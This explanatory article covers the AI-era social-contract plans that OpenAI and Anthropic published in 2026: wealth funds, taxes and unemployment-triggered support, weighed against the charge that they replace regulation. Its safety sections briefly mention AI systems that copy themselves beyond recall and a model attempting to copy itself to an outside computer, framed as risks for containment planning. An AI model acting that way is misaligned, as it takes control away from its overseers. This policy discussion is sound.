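# Social contracts for advanced AI proposed by AI companies, and the charge that they replace regulation

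## What the proposals are, and what regulation means here

A social contract is the shared understanding of what citizens, firms and the state owe one another. In the United States, for example, workers and their employers pay a payroll tax, and the state pays the workers a pension in old age. Nobody signs such a contract, and its terms change when the economy does. In 2026 two American AI developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), published plans for a new one. Both companies think AI may create great wealth while displacing many workers, and both propose that governments spread the wealth through investment funds, personal accounts, new taxes and stronger support for people who lose work. Critics say such plans take the place of binding rules on the companies that wrote the plans.

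### Why AI companies write about a social contract

The economic reasoning starts from the fact that most people live on wages. If AI does more of their work, more of the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and a state that relies on taxing wages loses revenue just as more people need its help. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2021), made this argument in an essay well before ChatGPT existed. He wrote that power would shift from labor to capital and that most people would be worse off unless public policy adapted. He wanted to tax companies and land rather than work, and to make every citizen a part-owner of the economy. He summed up his "new social contract" as "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one", meaning a guaranteed minimum for all and no cap on fortunes.

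Ownership matters to the argument because most households gain little when AI companies rise in value. The richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

The plans are mostly preparations for disruption that may come. Anthropic (2026) cited early evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But the Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to the US Congress, found no evidence as of July 2026 of widespread labor market disruption that it could attribute to AI (*AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, 2026).

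The companies cite American history to argue that governments can rise to such a change. The Progressive Era (roughly the 1890s to the 1910s) brought reforms including the first federal food and drug law. The New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's program of the 1930s, brought old-age pensions, unemployment insurance and a national minimum wage. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that industrial technology made societies richer, but that spreading the gains and protecting people took deliberate political choices, and that AI will require choices at least as ambitious. In 2021, Altman had cited Roosevelt to make the narrower point that a safety net that looked impossible can become law within five years.

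*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* objects to the comparison because of who did the bargaining. The New Deal followed decades of violent conflict between organized labor and employers, and industry leaders did not draft it with policymakers in a Washington workshop. OpenAI's own list of earlier reforms, which Gardels quotes, includes safety nets and wider access to education, which moved money or opportunity toward ordinary people. It also includes labor protections and safety standards, which restricted what companies could do. Anyone who takes the New Deal as a model for AI therefore has to say how much of each kind of reform they want.

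### Sharing gains and constraining conduct

A government can, for example, tax a drug company's profits and spend the money on clinics, but the tax doesn't stop the company from selling a dangerous drug. To prevent that, the government can forbid the company to sell a drug until trials have shown that it is safe, though this requirement doesn't move any money to patients.

Policies for sharing the gains from AI determine who receives the money, through levies on AI companies or on the use of their systems, funds that hold shares for the public, and income support. Rules on conduct can require a developer to test a model before release, hold a license, or compensate people the model harms (liability). They can also let a public authority block a release. A developer could meet either kind of requirement without the other, for example by giving the public a twentieth of its shares and still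 releasing an untested model.

Some tools both raise money and influence how AI is developed or used. A tax on AI use raises revenue and slows AI's spread by making it more expensive. A shareholder with voting rights can collect dividends and influence what a company does. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) noted that government investment could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as distribute wealth. Such influence is still weaker than a law, because other shareholders can outvote a minority owner, and a company can continue a taxed activity if it pays the tax.

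The terms for ways to share AI's gains are easy to mix up. A *public wealth fund* is an investment fund that a public body runs for all citizens, either paying them the returns or spending the returns on their behalf. Alaska's fund invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. A fund that a state runs is also called a sovereign wealth fund. An *equity stake* is a share of a company's ownership, which may or may not carry votes and dividends. The US government has owned a stake in the chipmaker Intel since August 2025. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) puts that stake at 9.9%.

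A *capital account* is an investment account in one person's name that starts with public or donated assets. The owner gains or loses with the account's value, whereas a wealth fund holds its assets in common. The federal government already seeds such accounts, called Trump Accounts, for newborn children. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that these can hold only index funds, which track a whole market, and not a stake in AI companies.

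*Binding regulation* means legal duties that a public authority or a court can enforce by imposing penalties or blocking a product. A health inspector who can fine a restaurant or shut its kitchen enforces binding regulation, but a restaurant association's pledge to keep kitchens clean is not binding, even if its members are sincere. In AI, the proposed duties fall mainly on the developers of *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time. Laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them.

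Under *federal preemption*, a US federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. A state cannot ordinarily require a nutrition label that differs from the federal one, so a cereal maker prints one label for the whole country. For AI companies, preemption can replace differing state duties with one strict federal standard. But if the federal rule is weak, or if Congress overrides the state laws and puts nothing in their place, companies end up with fewer duties than before.

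### How the plans appeared

The main events run from Altman's essay to the talks about government shareholdings in the summer of 2026.

- **16 March 2021:** Altman proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and private land each year and pay every adult in cash and shares.
- **14 October 2025:** Anthropic published nine economic policy ideas, most of them from outside researchers, and did not adopt the list as its own position.
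- **6 April 2026:** OpenAI published 20 ideas, among them a public wealth fund, and called them "a starting point for discussion".
- **5 June 2026:** President Donald Trump told reporters that making the public partners in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*.
- **10 June 2026:** Anthropic released a framework that ties economic support to the level of unemployment, and Fortune (2026) reported a $200 million research commitment alongside it.
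- **2 July 2026:** OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its latest valuation, according to a Financial Times report that reached a wider audience through The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026).
- **28 August 2026:** The Congressional Research Service told Congress that, as of July, nobody had publicly released details of the White House talks on such stakes.

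Anthropic's list of October 2025, the least known of these documents, illustrates the range of policies that economists were already discussing. It sorts nine ideas by how badly AI might disrupt work. Four would make sense in almost any future. The government could subsidize employers who create formal trainee positions, and Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the policy group American Compass suggest $10,000 a year. It could let businesses deduct the full cost of training workers, as they already can with much of their spending on AI systems. It could also close loopholes that large businesses use to avoid tax, and speed up permits for data centers, power plants and transmission lines.

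Two further ideas are meant for a situation in which wage declines and job losses are measurable. One is a program for workers displaced by automation, modeled on existing US aid for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade and starting at about $700 million a year. The other is a tax on computing power or on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process and that companies use to meter sales. The economists Lee Lockwood and Anton Korinek reason that the right tax depends on who the main consumers are. While people remain the main consumers, a tax on tokens sold to them may work well. If AI systems come to consume a large part of the economy's resources, that tax would miss much of the activity. A tax on computing hardware might catch more of it, but would also discourage investment.

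For the fastest and most disruptive future, the list includes sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, a national value-added tax (a tax on consumption that every other member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has), and a low-rate tax on business wealth alongside the tax on business income. The tax scholar David Gamage argues for taxing both wealth and income because companies can manipulate reported income and can dispute the value of assets, but find it harder to do both at once.

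Anthropic wrote that these proposals did not necessarily represent its own positions, but it gave its own view in two places. It had long advocated faster permits, from which it stands to benefit, and it said that taxes on computing and tokens deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue. By June 2026 it was recommending some of the proposals, such as training grants, in its own name. The nine ideas include no binding safety rule, such as one that would require a developer to test a model or let anyone stop a release. The paper was about economics, and Anthropic addressed testing elsewhere.

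### What other AI companies have put forward

Google has responded to the same worry with narrower proposals. In Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues' *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024), six of its leaders wrote about AI's potential to raise productivity and "power shared prosperity." In April 2026 the company set out a program to train 40,000 manufacturing workers in AI skills and bring apprenticeships to 15 more regions. It also backed bills in Congress on workforce training and better data about AI's economic effects, as Wall, its head of federal government affairs, explained in *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition*. Axios' *Inside Google's AI jobs push* (2026) reported that unions were likely to want stronger collective bargaining and protections for workers as well.

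Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published an essay on AI and jobs in June 2026, after graduating students booed mentions of AI at commencement ceremonies. He took their anger seriously, but the essay contained no policy changes, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's president responds to the AI backlash with a 3,000-word essay* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2017 that "we should explore ideas like universal basic income", a regular payment to everyone without conditions. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) collects that remark and similar ones from other technology executives.

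Elon Musk, who also controls an AI developer, has made the largest promises with the least detail. In June 2026 he proposed direct payments from the US Treasury to Americans, arguing that AI and robots would raise output enough to prevent inflation (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*). At the White House on 29 September he predicted an "age of abundance" with a universal *high* income (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). He made these statements in posts and spoken remarks. OpenAI and Anthropic are the main cases of companies with a written program that covers funds, taxes and income support together, and they are the two companies the Congressional Research Service names when it describes the industry's proposals.

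### Addition or replacement

Both companies say they want rules as well as shared gains. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of its paper, lists eleven ideas under access and prosperity and nine under safety and accountability, including audits of the most capable models. Anthropic presented its economic framework together with a second one, under which the government could block dangerous deployments. Supporters of the plans can therefore treat the two sets of policies as *complements*, meaning that one makes the other more likely or more useful. For instance, a tax on AI companies could pay for the inspectors who test their models.

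Critics see the companies' plans and regulation as *substitutes*, meaning that each makes the other less likely or less useful. When OpenAI's paper came out in April, Fortune (2026) reported the charge that the paper's ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism", along with complaints about how the company and its allies had fought AI bills. Here, the *replacement charge* is the claim that company-written plans for sharing AI's gains take the place of binding regulation, by design or in effect.

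A critic who claims that the companies designed their proposals to replace regulation needs evidence about motives, and the best available evidence is how the companies behaved when legislators proposed rules that would bind them. To argue that the proposals have this effect, whatever the intent, a critic can point to a mechanism instead. Legislators have limited time and may spend it on the fund. Voters who receive a dividend may press less hard for safety rules. A government that owns shares may lose money when it holds back a product, and Axios observed that a stake in OpenAI would give Washington a vested interest in decisions about releasing the company's models. Altman described a version of this problem in 2021, when he wrote that a nation of shareholders would still need strong leadership from its government to keep the desire for rising share prices from overriding the environment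 and human rights.

Governments already tax drug companies and regulate them at the same time, so a state could in principle do both with AI. The two sides disagree about whether a government that adopted these plans would go on to bind AI developers by law, or would bind them less because of the plans.

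## OpenAI's case: a public wealth fund and new institutions

OpenAI expects AI to change the economy faster than existing institutions can adapt. Its 13-page paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, released in April 2026, lists ideas for helping institutions catch up, from cash payments and shorter working weeks to plans for containing an AI system that has escaped human control. OpenAI said its policy staff and AI researchers developed the ideas together.

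### The premise and the principles

The paper is about preparing for *superintelligence*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) defined the term as software that can outperform humans at all kinds of tasks, and noted that no such software existed. OpenAI thinks superintelligence is close. On the day of the release, Altman discussed the paper with Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, and Adrien Ecoffet, a researcher. In the transcript, OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), Altman predicted "extremely capable models quite soon", though he allowed that progress might "hit some wall".

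The speakers also said that OpenAI's official goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that can do the work of the people who build AI. Such a system would disrupt the economy, because if it can do AI research, it can probably do much other intellectual work, and it could also speed up the development of its successors.

Gardels quotes OpenAI's view that "in normal times, the case for letting markets work on their own is strong", because competition and entrepreneurship have raised living standards. OpenAI makes an exception for technologies whose opportunities and risks existing institutions cannot manage. A bank that automates its call center saves money, for example, but nothing in the market replaces the payroll taxes that the call center's staff used to pay. OpenAI calls the remedy *industrial policy*. The term usually means government support for chosen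 industries, but OpenAI also uses it to cover taxes, welfare and safety institutions.

Three principles guide the list. The first is to share prosperity broadly, so that living standards rise through lower costs, better health and education, and more security. If only a few people control AI and benefit from it, OpenAI wrote, "we will have failed to deliver on its promise." The second is to mitigate risks, including economic disruption, misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and loss of control over powerful systems. The third is to democratize access, so that people everywhere have useful, affordable and private AI.

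Under the second principle, OpenAI asked governments for "common-sense AI regulation" that would protect children, reduce national security risks and encourage innovation. "Common-sense" could describe either a strict or a weak law. OpenAI also warned against *regulatory capture*, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors.

### The public wealth fund

The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in growth from AI. Allen and VandeHei (2026), in *Axios AM*, called it the most radical idea in the paper.

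In its April paper, OpenAI left open where the fund's first assets would come from and wrote that policymakers and AI companies should work this out together. Gardels recalls that Altman had earlier proposed a more specific plan, a yearly tax that highly valued companies would pay by giving the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value. A company worth $100 billion would hand over $2.5 billion of its shares in a year. It would not need cash to pay the tax, but each payment would reduce its other owners' share of the company.

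The fund could invest in diversified, long-term assets, including AI developers and other businesses that use AI. Holding both would protect citizens against a wrong guess about who will profit. If developers compete so hard that AI becomes cheap, most of the gains may go to the hospitals, banks and retailers that use it, and a fund holding only AI developers would miss those gains.

Finally, the fund could pay its returns directly to citizens, whatever wealth they started with. OpenAI left open how often the fund would pay and how much of its returns it would reinvest. A household's payment would depend on those choices and on the size of the first contribution to the fund.

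Altman soon took the idea to politicians. On 3 June he was due to visit the White House and meet the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, and Senator Bernie Sanders. His agenda included a vehicle for passing AI's financial windfall on to consumers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026). The size of the contribution, a 5% stake, emerged in July. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) reported that Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give the same share.

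### Taxes, hours and support for workers

According to CFO Dive, OpenAI warned that a shrinking tax base could threaten Social Security, which pays old-age pensions, and Medicaid, which covers health care for people on low incomes. The company suggested relying more on taxes on capital, such as higher taxes on corporate income and on the profits the wealthiest people make from selling assets. It also suggested exploring "taxes related to automated labor".

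Suppose an insurer replaces 100 claims clerks with an AI system, and the government loses the tax on their wages. A higher tax on profits would recover some of that money if the insurer keeps the savings, but not if competition forces it to cut its prices. A tax on automated labor would raise money either way, but officials would have to define and measure the work the system does. Altman favored this direction at the launch event. If AI does most of the world's intellectual work, he said, governments will probably have to explore "some way to tax that instead of taxing human income".

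OpenAI also proposed tax credits for employers who keep, retrain and invest in their workers, similar to existing credits for research and development, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The credits would reduce government revenue, so the package as a whole could raise or lose money depending on the rates.

The paper's *efficiency dividends* would turn productivity gains into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours. OpenAI suggested incentives for employers and unions to try a 32-hour week at full pay. If an employer cuts the week from 40 hours to 32, its workers must produce 25% more per hour to keep output the same. Some offices might manage that with AI, but a nursing home that needs someone on duty all night would have to hire more staff. Pilots are an inexpensive way to find out where the shorter week works.

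OpenAI meant some of these policies for a future economy. One speaker at the launch thought many of them would be "quite disruptive" today and should take effect only if AI causes disruption. The proposed safety net follows this logic. Governments would first make sure that existing programs, such as unemployment insurance and food aid, can cope with many more claimants. They would then choose measures of how many workers AI is displacing and set a threshold for each. Extra support would begin automatically when a measure passed its threshold and phase out once conditions stabilized. This support could include cash, longer unemployment benefits, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay.

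Automatic triggers let legislators settle the terms before a crisis, while they have time to debate them. Choosing which measure should trigger support is harder. If support depends on proof that AI caused the job losses, it may arrive late, because economists often need years to establish the cause. If it depends on total unemployment, it will also begin in an ordinary recession. That may be acceptable, since people who lose their jobs in a recession need help too, but it would cost more. Achiam said at the launch that he wanted new institutions to measure the economy in finer detail, with AI making the work cheaper.

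*Portable benefits* could be introduced before any disruption. Many Americans get health insurance and a retirement plan through their employer, so a worker who loses a job can also lose the insurance. OpenAI would separate health care, retirement and training from the employer so that workers keep them when they change jobs. "No one should lose their healthcare if they lose their job," one of the speakers said. The proposal leaves open who would pay once employers no longer do.

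OpenAI also has ideas about the work people would do next. It wants more jobs in care, education and community services, and direct support for people who care for relatives. It also wants to help workers start businesses in which AI handles overhead such as bookkeeping. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* objected that this last idea has no stated role for state or federal government and amounts to a product pitch.

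OpenAI proposed giving people who stay in their jobs a formal say in how their employers use AI. Achiam admitted that many workers are not eager to discuss this because they are wondering whether AI will replace them. He thought that AI companies should first argue for policies that support people "no matter what", and that workers and unions could then discuss matters such as workplace surveillance with more confidence.

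### Access to AI and the power to run it

OpenAI's proposed "Right to AI" would treat access to AI as essential infrastructure. The Decoder reported that OpenAI put this access on a par with literacy and electricity. Under the proposal, access would be affordable for workers, small businesses, schools, libraries and communities that lack good services, and it would come with training.

It is unclear how much AI a person would be entitled to. The paper's third principle is that taking part in the economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models", some of which may need restrictions for safety. But at the launch, one speaker wanted many people to have "high compute" services capable enough to help start a company or make a scientific discovery. A school with a basic chatbot and a company running thousands of AI agents would both have access to AI, but the company could do far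 more with it.

OpenAI proposes to reduce this inequality by building more computing capacity. The speakers argued that if computing power stays scarce, the richest people and companies will bid up its price until few others can afford it. Data centers need a lot of electricity, so the paper also calls for a larger power grid. Governments could offer utilities financial incentives and make it easier to obtain components such as advanced conductors, which are power lines that carry more current. OpenAI would gain from cheaper electricity and more customers. Households could also gain, provided that they do not pay for the new lines and power plants through their electricity bills.

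The last idea in the economic half is a network of AI-equipped laboratories. AI can generate hypotheses faster than scientists can test them, so OpenAI wants enough laboratories to test these hypotheses and turn the results into products such as medicines.

### Safety and oversight

Altman said at the launch that the paper gives so much space to what society, as well as developers, should do because he now expects many AI systems, including open-source models that anyone can download and modify. Early AI safety researchers expected only a few powerful systems, and thought the world would be fine if those behaved well. Even if every large company stopped its own models from helping hackers, Altman argued, hackers could use an open-source one.

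Altman therefore wants what OpenAI calls *resilience*, meaning defenses that work even when a developer has been careless. Developers could give trusted security teams early access to a new model so they can fix software flaws before attackers find them. Governments would need systems to detect outbreaks of engineered diseases and develop treatments quickly. He added that none of this gets OpenAI "off the hook" for making its own systems safe. His argument supports public defenses, which no company can build alone. It also supports binding rules, because other companies' safety promises do not restrain a careless developer.

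The audits come closest to such a rule. OpenAI wants standards and a network of auditors now, to "prepare for a future" in which a narrow set of highly capable models, limited to those that pose national security risks, would require audits before and after release. In June OpenAI went further, proposing mandatory evaluations by CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments", according to *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* on the blog thezvi. OpenAI later urged Congress to pass a safety law before it adjourned, which the company said would apply only to the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems.

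OpenAI would have companies report failures, misuse and near misses to the authorities, which would let companies learn from one another's mistakes. Ecoffet compared this with aviation, where even a minor near miss goes into a shared database so that other companies can take precautions. In AI, a near miss might be a model that tries and fails to copy itself to an outside computer. The system's value depends on how complete the reports are, and companies have a reason not to report embarrassing failures unless the law requires reports or protects those who make them.

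*Containment playbooks* are response plans for dangerous AI systems that have already spread. OpenAI acknowledged that some systems "cannot be easily recalled", because they act on their own and can copy themselves. Governments and companies would agree in advance on who does what. A playbook limits the damage after a release that an audit beforehand might have prevented.

OpenAI chose firmer language for governments than for companies. It wants "clear legal and technical limits" on how governments use AI, along with stronger oversight. For AI companies, it would "encourage" forms of corporate governance that build in accountability to the public. Governments can use AI to watch or punish their own citizens, which is a good reason to be strict with them. But the governance of a company that controls a superintelligent system would also affect the public, and OpenAI did not explain why encouragement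 would be enough.

The remaining safety ideas include systems for detecting misuse, ways to check where AI output came from, and representative processes through which the public could influence how AI systems behave. OpenAI also proposed a network of national AI institutes that would share information about risks, coordinate tests and respond to crises. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026)).

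Achiam wanted to go beyond the paper. He said that private companies have too little outside oversight to manage the transition alone, and that governments move slowly. He suggested institutions somewhere between the two, which could try out new social services, but described this as "spitballing".

### Who would have to act

OpenAI attached a clear legal duty to only a few of the 20 ideas. For many of them, it did not specify who would be responsible.

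| Idea | Who would act | Legal duty | Figure, date or company commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker voice | Employers | Unspecified | None |
| AI-first entrepreneurs | Policymakers, in no specific role | No | None |
| Right to AI | Unspecified | No duty on any supplier | None |
| Modern tax base | Legislators | Yes, on taxpayers | No tax rates |
| Public wealth fund | Policymakers and AI companies | Undecided | No amount |
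| Grid expansion | Governments and utilities | No, incentives | None |
| Efficiency dividends | Employers and unions | No, incentives and pilots | 32-hour week at full pay |
| Adaptive safety nets | Governments | Yes, on governments | No threshold values |
| Portable benefits | Unspecified | Unspecified | None |
| Human-centered work | Governments | No, financial support | None |
| Scientific discovery | Governments and laboratories | No, investment | None |
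| Safety systems for emerging risks | Unspecified | No | None |
| AI trust stack | Unspecified | No | None |
| Audits of frontier AI | Standard-setters, auditors and developers | Yes, in future, for a few models | No start date |
| Containment playbooks | Governments and developers | No, joint planning | None |
| Mission-aligned governance | AI companies | No, encouragement | None |
| Limits on government use | Governments | Yes, on governments | None |
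| Public input | Unspecified | No | None |
| Incident reporting | AI companies and authorities | Unspecified | None |
| International network | National AI institutes | No, cooperation | None |

The tax changes and the audits are the only ideas that would clearly bind AI companies, and only the audits concern how they test and release models. A legislature could also make incident reporting or worker consultation compulsory. The only figure is the 32-hour week, which applies to employers in general. This fits a paper that OpenAI offered as a starting point, but it also means a government could adopt most of the list without requiring anything new of OpenAI.

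### Altman's defense

In an interview with Allen and VandeHei, Altman said of the ideas, "Some will be good. Some will be bad." He said he felt "a sense of urgency" and wanted a serious debate to begin. At the launch event he said that, in his experience, the public and its leaders are more likely to decide well when they have had time to debate the options before a decision is due.

He considered cyberattacks and biological attacks the most immediate threats. Asked about a cyberattack that could shake the world within the year, he replied, "I think that's totally possible." He also said that the danger of terrorists using AI to create new pathogens would not be theoretical for much longer.

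Allen and VandeHei pointed out that Altman has reason to exaggerate what AI can do, because it helps him raise money at higher valuations. They also saw the paper as an attempt to influence regulation before it affected OpenAI. They disclosed that their outlet has a commercial agreement with OpenAI. Altman's forecast could be right despite his self-interest, and several of the proposals would be useful even if it is wrong. Portable benefits and a working unemployment system, for example, would help people through an ordinary recession.

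### The workshop and the grants

OpenAI promised to collect public feedback on the paper, offer research grants and provide a place for discussion in Washington. It had received more than 400 responses by 9 June, when it announced that it was no longer accepting submissions by email.

The discussions are to take place at the OpenAI Workshop, the company's first Washington office, which is planned to open in May. Hoodline's *OpenAI Turns Penn Quarter Office Into AI Showroom for Power Brokers* (2026) described an area where lawmakers and officials could try the company's products and attend briefings. In Semafor's *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*, Lehane was open about the commercial purpose: "Our technology is our best advocate, our best educator, our best lobbyist." Officials who use the technology may understand it better when they write laws about it, but at the Workshop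 they learn from a company that those laws would govern.

The grants are more open to criticism of OpenAI's ideas. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required each applicant to pick a proposal from the paper to "develop, evaluate, or challenge". The company offered up to $100,000 per grant. On 17 August it named 14 projects, which share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for its models (OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026)). Chalfant noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026) that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum.

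Several projects address gaps in the April paper. The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute will link signs of labor market disruption to policy responses, a link that an automatic safety net would need. The Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits that people keep when they change jobs, and prototype "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. The Tax Foundation will compare ways to replace lost revenue from taxes on wages. The European Centre for International Political Economy will compare forms of shared ownership, including employee ownership, pension funds and social wealth funds.

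Nine of the projects concern the economy and five concern resilience. Among the resilience projects, the Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself without control and work out when companies should alert the government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative will test whether countries can legally share information about biological risks from AI. Yonsei University in South Korea will study whether AI can help assess how well the country's parliament oversees the government.

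None of the 14 projects, as OpenAI describes them, would develop the audits of frontier models. Applicants chose their own topics, so this gap may reflect who applied rather than what OpenAI wanted. Still, the grants do little to advance audits, the idea that would most clearly bind developers.

The projects have not yet reported results. They run for six months, and OpenAI expects findings in 2027. If the company meets its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, legislators will have about a year to turn those findings into law before then.

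## Anthropic's case: support that rises with unemployment, alongside mandatory testing

On 10 June 2026, two months after OpenAI's list of 20 ideas, Anthropic published its Economic Policy Framework, a plan in which government support grows as unemployment rises. It released the plan with a proposal for mandatory safety testing and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Governments usually expect that raising taxes to reduce inequality will cost them some economic growth. Anthropic's chief executive suspects that AI will change this trade-off. AI could make the economy grow very fast while replacing human thinking more broadly and quickly than earlier technologies replaced other kinds of work. A country might then have both record output and lasting unemployment. It could afford to support people who had lost their jobs, but it would need ways to collect the money and pay it out.

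### Support at 5% and 10% unemployment

Some of the preparations don't depend on the unemployment rate. Anthropic wants governments to measure AI's effects on work in more detail and to require AI developers, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their systems and what happens to workers. A small government unit would track AI's effects in each sector and warn when a policy response was needed. States would also modernize the computer systems that pay unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, many of these systems took months to deliver emergency benefits and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

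The plan's first tier covers an economy with about 5% unemployment, in which the headline figures look normal but workers' skills are losing value. Its main proposal is to extend the federal accounts for newborns to young adults and to workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Owners could withdraw money to retrain or to move for a job, and the accounts could hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic admits that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 grows to about $2,000 in ten years and $7,600 in thirty, so the accounts have to start long before people need them.

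Anthropic did not specify how the accounts would get AI shares. If the companies donated shares, their existing owners would bear the cost. If the accounts bought shares at the market price, the public would supply the money and the companies would give up nothing.

The first tier also includes tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles instead of laying them off. Anthropic warns that such credits can keep unproductive companies in business and attract fraud. Other measures would make it easier to enter licensed occupations and would fund training linked to particular employers, which has a better record than general government retraining.

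Like OpenAI, Anthropic proposes wage insurance for people who have to take a pay cut. Suppose an accountant loses a $70,000 job and finds one that pays $50,000. A program that covers half the loss would pay her $10,000 a year for a limited time. If the payment persuades her to take the job sooner, the government saves on unemployment benefits and collects more income tax. Anthropic cites American research in which these savings covered the program's cost, as well as studies from Canada and Germany with less encouraging results. AI could weaken the case further. Wage insurance pays only people who have found a new job, so it does little when employers stop hiring, and a graduate who has never worked has no lost wage to insure.

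The second tier begins at about 10% unemployment, roughly the peak that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Since 1970 a federal program has lengthened unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment, but its triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states. It cites evidence from the last two recessions that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work.

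People who had used up their benefits would receive monthly payments for basic needs, as would new entrants who had searched for a job for some time without finding one. The payments would be higher for those who took jobs in fields with too few workers, such as elder care.

At this level of unemployment, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to slow the displacement of workers. These would have to cover every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. This is the only part of the economic plan that could restrain the use of AI with a binding rule, and it has almost no detail. Such a rule might, for example, require employers to get permission for mass layoffs or developers to limit sales. Anthropic's shorter summary of the plan mentions only incentives.

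*Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report from the Washington research institute Brookings, lists "brakes" on automation among the responses governments should consider now. It cites early state policies that keep a human involved in automated work. Anthropic would hold off on such brakes until unemployment had more than doubled from its present level.

### Unprecedented unemployment

The third tier begins when unemployment exceeds historical peaks, but Anthropic gives no figure. If the relevant peak is the Great Depression, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, the second tier would have to cover unemployment rates from 10% to about 25%.

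Many people would then need an income for years. Anthropic would let their benefits converge on a common floor, because paying people in proportion to their old salaries becomes harder to justify over time. A former lawyer and a former cashier would eventually receive the same amount.

Anthropic lists several ways to raise the money, including higher taxes on capital gains, taxes on consumption, and levies on AI use, which could be based on tokens, computing power or revenue. The money could pay for a universal basic income or larger capital accounts, and the public could also own part of the AI industry through sovereign wealth funds. Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" from this list. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), therefore overstates the company's position in its headline. Amodei came closer to proposing such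 a tax in his essay, where he wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" could finance a basic income.

The third tier recommends more public spending on work such as teaching and care, which has long-standing staff shortages and may be harder to automate. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would make such jobs the priority. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), he argues that governments should maintain full employment rather than rely on cash to compensate people who lose work. Anthropic agrees that money is not enough, but it focuses on financial support because it considers that the easier problem to solve.

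Some policies from the earlier tiers could do harm in the third. A tax credit for keeping people employed helps in a temporary slump, but if most work has permanently disappeared, it ties income to jobs when people need an income without them. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its own measures in that case.

### The trigger, and where unemployment stands

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as the main trigger because it is familiar, is published regularly and directly reflects the health of the labor market. With this trigger, officials also don't have to prove that AI caused the job losses.

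The official unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one, so it misses people who have stopped looking and people who keep a job at lower pay. *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, an issue of Windfall Trust's newsletter on AI economics, called the rate a "lagged lower bound" on the number of people affected and suggested watching hiring and labor force participation instead. Anthropic does tell governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income, but its plan sets no threshold for any of them.

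In November 2026, for example, employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people, Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Hourly wages had risen 3% in a year, while prices had risen 3.7%. When Anthropic published its plan in June, the latest unemployment rate was 4.3%, so by its chosen measure the labor market has since improved.

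Even so, counting the people who recently left the labor force would not bring the unemployment rate close to 10%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 6.9 million unemployed people in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The labor force shrank by about a million over the year. If all those people had stayed and looked for work without success, the rate would be about 4.6%, and some of them surely retired or left for other reasons.

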